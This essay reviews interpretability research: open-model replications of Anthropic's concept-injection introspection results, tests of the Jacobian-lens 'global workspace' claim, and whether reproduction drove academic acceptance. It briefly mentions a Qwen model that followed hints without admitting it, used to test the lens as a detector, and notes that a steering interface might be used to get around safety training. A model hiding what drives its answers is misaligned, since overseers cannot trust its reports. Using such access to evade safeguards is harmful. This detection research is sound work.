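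In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the injection had ended before the question came. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still showed signs of detecting it. Adding background information about introspection to the prompt improved Qwen's accuracy but reduced that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 75.2% to 37.9%. A test with only one version of the prompt could therefore have underestimated either model.

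The largest test, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), built on Parikh's code and used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Reported an injected thought, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
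| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Claude's 20%, because Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several strengths and left out incoherent answers. Qwen had no false alarms, but in only 30 trials, so its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. That is enough to explain the results at its weakest layers but not at its best ones.

The useful strengths also differed between models. Lindsey got the best results from Claude at strengths of 2 and 4, while Lederman and Mahowald used 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and kept only 7 to 10 for Llama. A replicator who used Lindsey's setting of 2 on Qwen or Llama might well have found nothing.

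Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls than Lindsey. Like him, they found little sign that injection makes a model answer yes to unrelated questions. But they also kept the experiment's wording and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. With injections at many layers, the models answered yes as often as they did when asked about themselves. At those layers, injection seems to produce a yes to any question phrased like the experiment's.

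At other layers, Qwen said yes clearly more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than when asked control questions, but the bias towards yes remained. In one such setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The bias therefore explains some of the detections but not all. Lindsey's article doesn't report this kind of control for Claude.

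### Apples

When Qwen reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses would likely be related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, then guess a common, concrete word. On this account, they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to write about it.

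Their other experiments support this. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it reported injected thoughts about as often as before, but with injections at the later layers it named the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With an injection at layer 35, a correct name first appeared after about 43 words on average, and a wrong one after about 12.

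Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen's stored activations still held information about which concept had been injected after the injection ended. They see this as evidence that the content matters. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that raise a word's probability without the model detecting the injection.

The published results on Claude can't settle the disagreement. Lindsey required Claude to report the thought before naming it, but a model could pass by noticing only a disturbance, if the injection then pushed it towards the right word. His data contain a hint of the same guessing. When a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals gave false alarms, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

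Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also studied open-weight models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey was one of their advisers, so their work is not independent. In a summary of the paper, Macar reports no false alarms across several prompts and says that the ability is missing from base models and emerges in later training. A negative result on a base model would therefore provide little evidence about whether size matters.

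Experiments on open models have confirmed that a language model can sometimes detect an injected concept. The evidence that it can identify the concept is weaker, because models name the concept correctly less often than they detect it, and the injection itself may produce the correct name. The experiments don't support the idea that only the most capable models have this ability, since it appears in a model with 32 billion parameters and Qwen outperformed the larger Llama.

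### A global workspace

Anthropic made a broader claim in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argued that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. They compared this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

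They found these representations with the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what an activation in a middle layer disposes the model to write. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a tiny change in the activation at token $t$ on the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones, over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]\qquad (t'\ge t)$$

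Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it to the final layer's representation, and the model's last step then computes a score for every token from the result. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) but the final layer represents it as (0, 1). The *logit lens* applies the last step directly to the middle layer's activation, so it would give the wrong word unless the activation were first multiplied by a $J_\ell$ that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

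Reading a word with the lens does not show that the model uses it, so the researchers also swapped words inside the model. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to make it name a different one. Swapping along the lens's directions put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers on 88% of trials. They then split ordinary concept directions into two parts, one made of a few lens directions and the other containing the rest. The first part held 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part.

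The control was far from complete. The community article *J-Space* (2026) describes a test of whether one swap would redirect the answers to several kinds of question. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

### Outside tests of the workspace

Anthropic's code for the lens, *jacobian-lens*, is a reference implementation that the company doesn't maintain. Researchers can also download *Jacobian Lens*, a set of lenses already fitted to open models.

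Nanda's replication for the invited commentary, which he describes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, used Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two junior researchers averaged over 25 texts instead of 1,000, and found that a coding agent could do most of the work. They also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts and about an hour on eight data-centre chips, but didn't check it thoroughly. The method therefore takes little enough computing time for outsiders to test it on very large open models.

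Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then look up "Paris", or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without an intermediate step. If there is no intermediate step, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should have about the same effect. On Claude, swapping the intermediate worked much better in the layers where the workspace operates, which supports the two-step explanation. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation is harder to dismiss there.

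Other people have rebuilt parts of the method. *JLence* describes a re-implementation on a Mac for four models with up to 9 billion parameters, written in the belief that no public code existed. *J-Space* tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied Anthropic's unmodified code to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The original lens gave poor readings. Measuring effects on a different point in the computation improved them, and swapping words then changed the answers as predicted.

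*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits the claim less well. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic problems with a suggested value, which it adopted 46.7% of the time. They then replaced parts of its activations with the corresponding parts from runs where it had rejected the value. Replacing the workspace part with a random direction had no effect. When they also swapped everything outside the workspace, Llama never adopted the value. On this task, the representations outside the workspace were evidently enough to change the decision.

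Some of the workspace's properties may also come from the lens itself. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, last over many tokens and stay similar across contexts. It is therefore less surprising that these directions have broad influence. The swaps that changed Claude's reasoning are stronger evidence, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that effect.

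A reader who commented on Nanda's review had run one informal test of the lens as a detector, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set before running the test.

Outside researchers have confirmed that the lens finds unspoken intermediate words in several open models. They have tested less of the claim that these words form a workspace that flexible reasoning depends on, and their results so far qualify it.

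### What a lab could release without the weights

The easiest way for a lab to help outsiders test its claim is to publish a complete record of the experiment. For the introspection claim, the record would include every prompt, concept, layer and strength, with Claude's full answer on every trial, including the failures. Outsiders could then count Claude's wrong guesses and see whether they cluster on "apple". They could also grade the answers with a different judge, since Lindsey used another Claude model to grade them.

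A lab could also run its experiment on an open-weight model and publish the results next to those for its own model. Replicators could use the open-model result as a positive control, and if they couldn't match it, they would know to check their own code before doubting the claim. Results for smaller and less trained versions of the closed model would show whether the ability depends on size or on later training.

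With recorded activations for a fixed set of prompts, others could recompute the output of a lens or dictionary, but they couldn't test a swap or an injection, which requires running the model with altered activations. A lab could let vetted researchers run such tests through an interface that adds a direction they supply and returns the text, without showing them the weights. The lab might worry that people would use the interface to get around the model's safety training, so it could limit the layers, strengths and number of queries.

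When outside researchers can't access a model, the lab can run their experiments for them. Anthropic has done this informally. Dehaene and colleagues say the workspace article changed while they were writing their commentary on it, partly in response to their questions. One added analysis showed that when Claude reads ambiguous evidence, the workspace quickly settles on one interpretation, as the neuroscientists' theory predicts for conscious perception. In a more formal version, critics would choose the experiment and the criteria in advance, and the lab would commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, which stops injecting a concept before the model answers, would be a good candidate because it could show whether Claude recognises the concept or is only pushed into naming it.

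## Did reproduction bring academic acceptance?

Academic papers cite Anthropic's results on Claude even though nobody outside the company can test them. This doesn't fit well with the natural explanation of how its web articles found a place in research, which is that outsiders reproduced the claims and academics then accepted the ones that held up. That explanation assumes that acceptance followed reproduction, that reproduced claims were accepted more widely than the rest, and that academics would not have accepted the claims without reproduction.

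Acceptance can mean that a conference publishes a paper building on a claim, that a research group adopts the method, or that a scientist believes the finding. A group can train sparse autoencoders to expose their faults, and publish the results at a conference, without believing all the claims made for the method.

### The order of events

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences, the largest of which include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. One early conference paper to use induction heads was *Interpretability in the Wild* (ICLR 2023), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence and found induction heads among the parts involved. The table lists papers like this alongside the dates of Anthropic's articles.

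| Finding | Anthropic's web article | Early reproduction | Early open release | A reviewed paper that builds on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 8 March 2022 | Scherlis and Lieberum, beneath the article | TransformerLens, 2022 | Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2023 |
| Superposition | 14 September 2022 | Sachan, McGrath, Wu and Mossing, before publication | Anthropic's notebook, with the article | Cunningham and colleagues, ICLR 2024 |
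| Sparse autoencoders | 4 October 2023 | Nanda, beneath the article | Nanda's code and two autoencoders, 2023 | OpenAI's top-k paper, ICLR 2025 |
| Crosscoders | October 2024 | Kissane and colleagues, the same month | Their code and crosscoder, the same month | Minder and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop |
| Circuit tracing | March 2025 | Goodfire and EleutherAI, by mid-June 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 | Hanna and colleagues, BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop |

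The reproduction comes before the reviewed paper in every row, but the order would be the same even if no academic had read the reproductions. Anthropic invited the first reproductions of three of the five findings before it published the articles, and a conference paper takes months to write and review.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that separately studied how language models work internally. One consisted of computational linguists, who had run the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018. The other formed around Anthropic's articles and worries about dangerous AI. Until mid-2023, this second community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many of the linguists didn't know it existed. Some of its members argued against publishing in academic venues because they feared the work would speed up the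 development of dangerous AI.

The lack of conference papers before 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what academics thought of the claims, because few people had submitted any. The early replications appeared on the same blogs and comment pages, which also limited the effect they could have had. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that replications, criticisms and negative results are still scattered across social media threads, forum posts and private messages, where people outside a small circle rarely find them.

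Anthropic posted some of its articles to arXiv, a server academics use to share papers before peer review. "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared there on 21 September 2022, a week after its web publication. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed the same month, six months after its web publication. The arXiv versions gave academics a conventional reference to cite, but neither article had been peer-reviewed.

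### What academics cite

Academics often cite an unreviewed web article next to a reviewed paper on the same subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, cite Bricken and colleagues' web article on sparse autoencoders together with Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which had been through review at ICLR.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use colours to separate reviewed from unreviewed sources. They write that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, citing Cunningham's reviewed paper and Anthropic's unreviewed *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Cunningham's team worked on much smaller models, so the claim about scale depends on the unreviewed article, which outsiders can't reproduce on the same model.

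The survey also shows why citation counts for web articles are unreliable. Its bibliography lists the same web address twice, once under Anthropic with the date October 2024 and once under Bricken and colleagues with the date December 2024. Anyone counting citations would have to find and merge such entries by hand.

Peer review doesn't necessarily test a paper's results, because reviewers usually read the paper and seldom have time to run the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, which took human experts an average of 2.2 hours each. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, mainly because of errors in running the code. AI agents had written 20 of the 30, so the figure is weaker evidence about human work, although some of the human-written code had the same faults. An AI evaluator that could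 run the code agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it didn't have the code or couldn't run it.

Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small neural networks learn an abstract kind of arithmetic. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared directly.

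### Did reproduced claims do better?

Edward Raff's *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) asked more broadly whether reproducible work gets more citations. An earlier study had concluded that work that can't be reproduced gets more. Raff modeled how quickly citations accumulate, instead of counting the total after a fixed number of years. He found that reproducible work probably does get more citations in machine learning and medicine, but found no relationship in other fields.

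That gives the second premise some support, but it doesn't show that reproduction causes citations. Raff also found that papers with published code and thorough references tend to have more citations. Careful researchers may publish code, cite thoroughly and produce results that others can reproduce, and published code attracts users whether or not anyone has checked the result.

Outsiders tested two claims in Anthropic's 2022 article at different times, which allows a closer comparison. They immediately confirmed that induction heads exist, but didn't test whether these heads account for most in-context learning in large models until 2024 and 2025. If reproduction decides what academics accept, the first claim should have spread further than the second.

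Induction heads have become a standard example in interpretability, which is some sign of academic acceptance. Saphra and Wiegreffe use them as their example of a mechanistic explanation, and describe the behaviour that outsiders had confirmed, in which a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". They add that this explains only one step, and that a complete account would also have to say how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the head finds into a prediction. A teaching chapter on the website of the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, instead covers the role of induction heads in in-context learning, which is the subject of the disputed claim. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three separate chapters. A reader who meets induction heads in a course may not learn which of the original claims anyone has tested.

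*Scaling Monosemanticity* is the clearest counterexample to the idea that reproduction brought academic acceptance. It appeared in May 2024, and by October Saphra and Wiegreffe had cited it among the follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 article, before the open-weight comparisons with prompts and probes came out in 2025.

Crosscoders don't fit the premise either. Outsiders reproduced Anthropic's result within weeks, and although Minder and colleagues later corrected it, the method stayed in use. According to the survey's bibliography, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used crosscoders in a paper at the 2026 main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) to follow how a model's representations of language develop during training.

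### Who did the reproducing

In an earlier study, Raff tested whether 255 machine-learning papers could be reproduced independently. According to Analytics India Magazine, the study excluded any paper whose authors had a significant relationship with the reproducers, such as coworkers, academic advisers or close friends. A paper counted as reproducible if independently written code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

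Few of the best-known reproductions of Anthropic's work would satisfy that rule. Nanda had co-written the induction-heads article with at least five people who also co-wrote the 2023 article that he later replicated. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, reported in February that he was about to join DeepMind, so he was working for a competitor when he did the replication in October. That removes one motive for a favourable result, but his former colleagues still gave him advice.

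Other replicators moved in the opposite direction. Jeffrey Wu, who reproduced the toy models while at OpenAI, is listed with an Anthropic affiliation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Hoagy Cunningham and Callum McDougall co-authored Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, and McDougall then led the paper on DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. Tom McGrath, who corrected the toy-model article while at DeepMind, had published research with Goodfire by 2025.

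It would be unfair to call this collusion, because the field is small, labs want to hire people who can rebuild a method, and several of these people published results that undercut the original claims. But their agreement with a lab is weaker evidence than agreement from researchers with no ties to it. The job moves could also explain academic acceptance, since people take methods, habits and opinions with them when they change jobs. An idea could spread this way even if no replication had been published.

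### Other explanations

Anthropic's standing is an obvious alternative explanation for academic acceptance. Barez and colleagues advise caution with unreviewed sources but tell readers not to assume they are worse, partly because some come from leading research organisations and may have been through substantial internal review. That is a reason to trust a lab's article even if nobody has reproduced its results. Another review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), accepts preprints and technical reports that come with tools or empirical analysis, and its eligibility rules do not require reproduction.

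Sparse autoencoders offer a rough test of whether reproduction brought academic acceptance. Conjecture's report and the Cunningham team's reproduction of it both came before Anthropic's article, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace a "flurry" of later work to the Anthropic article, citing 11 examples from 2024. They also note that computational linguists had been interested in sparse encodings since at least 2018.

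Anthropic's name is unlikely to be the only reason its article drew more attention. The article had much stronger evidence than Conjecture's inconclusive report, and the Cunningham paper had come out only a few weeks earlier, too soon to show how much attention it would have attracted alone. No little-known group published a clear, interactive article with strong results, so it is hard to separate the effect of the writing from that of the name.

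The evidence that free models and tools brought academic acceptance is stronger than the evidence that reproduction did. SAEBench, one of the main reviewed papers on sparse autoencoders, reached ICML in 2025. Its author list in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* includes Johnny Lin, who created the free tool Neuronpedia, and Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, who wrote the free library SAELens. Academic critics depended on free materials too. AxBench, from Stanford researchers, and a study comparing sparse autoencoders with ordinary classifiers both used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Much of this academic work could have happened without any reproduction.

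Training programmes brought many researchers into interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has become a key entry point since 2021 for researchers from outside machine learning. Lan and colleagues credit ARENA, a free curriculum, with organising the field's experimental methods, but say such courses don't teach people to audit a finished study. Bloom and Clément Dumas worked on reproductions as trainees mentored by Nanda. In these cases the programme led to both the reproduction and the researcher's later papers, so reproductions and papers would tend to appear together even if the reproductions had persuaded nobody.

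Attention can also come before reproduction. People choose to replicate results that already excite them, which is probably why Kissane's team rebuilt the crosscoder within weeks. A less exciting claim might have gone untested for years. Some of the link between reproduction and acceptance would then exist because interest in a claim leads to both.

### Cited, used and doubted

When the two communities met, the academics' main complaint was about novelty. Computational linguists said the newcomers were reinventing or rediscovering methods from a literature they hadn't read. Replicating a result couldn't answer this complaint, because it doesn't show that the result is new.

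Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why many linguists adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They also mention the newer community's energy and popularity, and the millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism. Researchers could adopt the label for these reasons without believing any particular finding. It is also unclear how far the label has spread, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academia has not broadly adopted it.

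Some papers cite Anthropic's work to criticise it. A 2026 position paper audits ten interpretability papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It finds fault with the field's practice and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. On all four of the audit's criteria, Anthropic's two web articles got the same marks as the paper on automated circuit search by Conmy and colleagues, which passed review at NeurIPS.

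*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades families of interpretability methods on falsifiability, predictability and reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" on the first two and fail the third, which ordinary probes pass. Paulo and Belrose's finding that two training runs can share fewer than half their features would justify a low mark for reproducibility. By then, sparse autoencoders had been a regular subject of conference papers for two years, so at least some academics took up the method while judging that its results don't reproduce.

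### Papers by replicators

The strongest evidence for the original account is that outsiders and trainees who reproduced work from web articles went on to write papers that academics could review and accept. Cunningham and Riggs Smith's reproduction of a lab's experiment grew into an ICLR paper that academics now cite alongside Anthropic's article. Dumas replicated the crosscoder before writing a paper with Minder that appeared at an ICLR workshop. The circuit-tracer paper brought a method from Anthropic's website to BlackboxNLP, the linguists' workshop, which had struggled to attract the newer community a few years earlier.

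This supports a narrower claim, that reproduction helped bring Anthropic's methods into academic venues, though the reproductions were not always independent. Labs could also submit their own work, as OpenAI's researchers did with their research on sparse autoencoders, which ICLR accepted. Anthropic could have done the same with its articles. It is much harder to say whether academics would have been as interested without the replications, because outsiders tried to rebuild the method behind every prominent claim from a famous lab in this period.

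A fairer test would choose the claims to replicate at random, so that excitement about a result couldn't influence the choice. Lan and colleagues mention a group called Second Look Research, which aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. If it replicated a random half of a set of recent articles and compared how other researchers cited and used the two halves over the next few years, the difference would show how much replication affects a claim's later use. Someone would also have to read the citing papers to separate those that rely on a claim from those that only mention it or dispute it.
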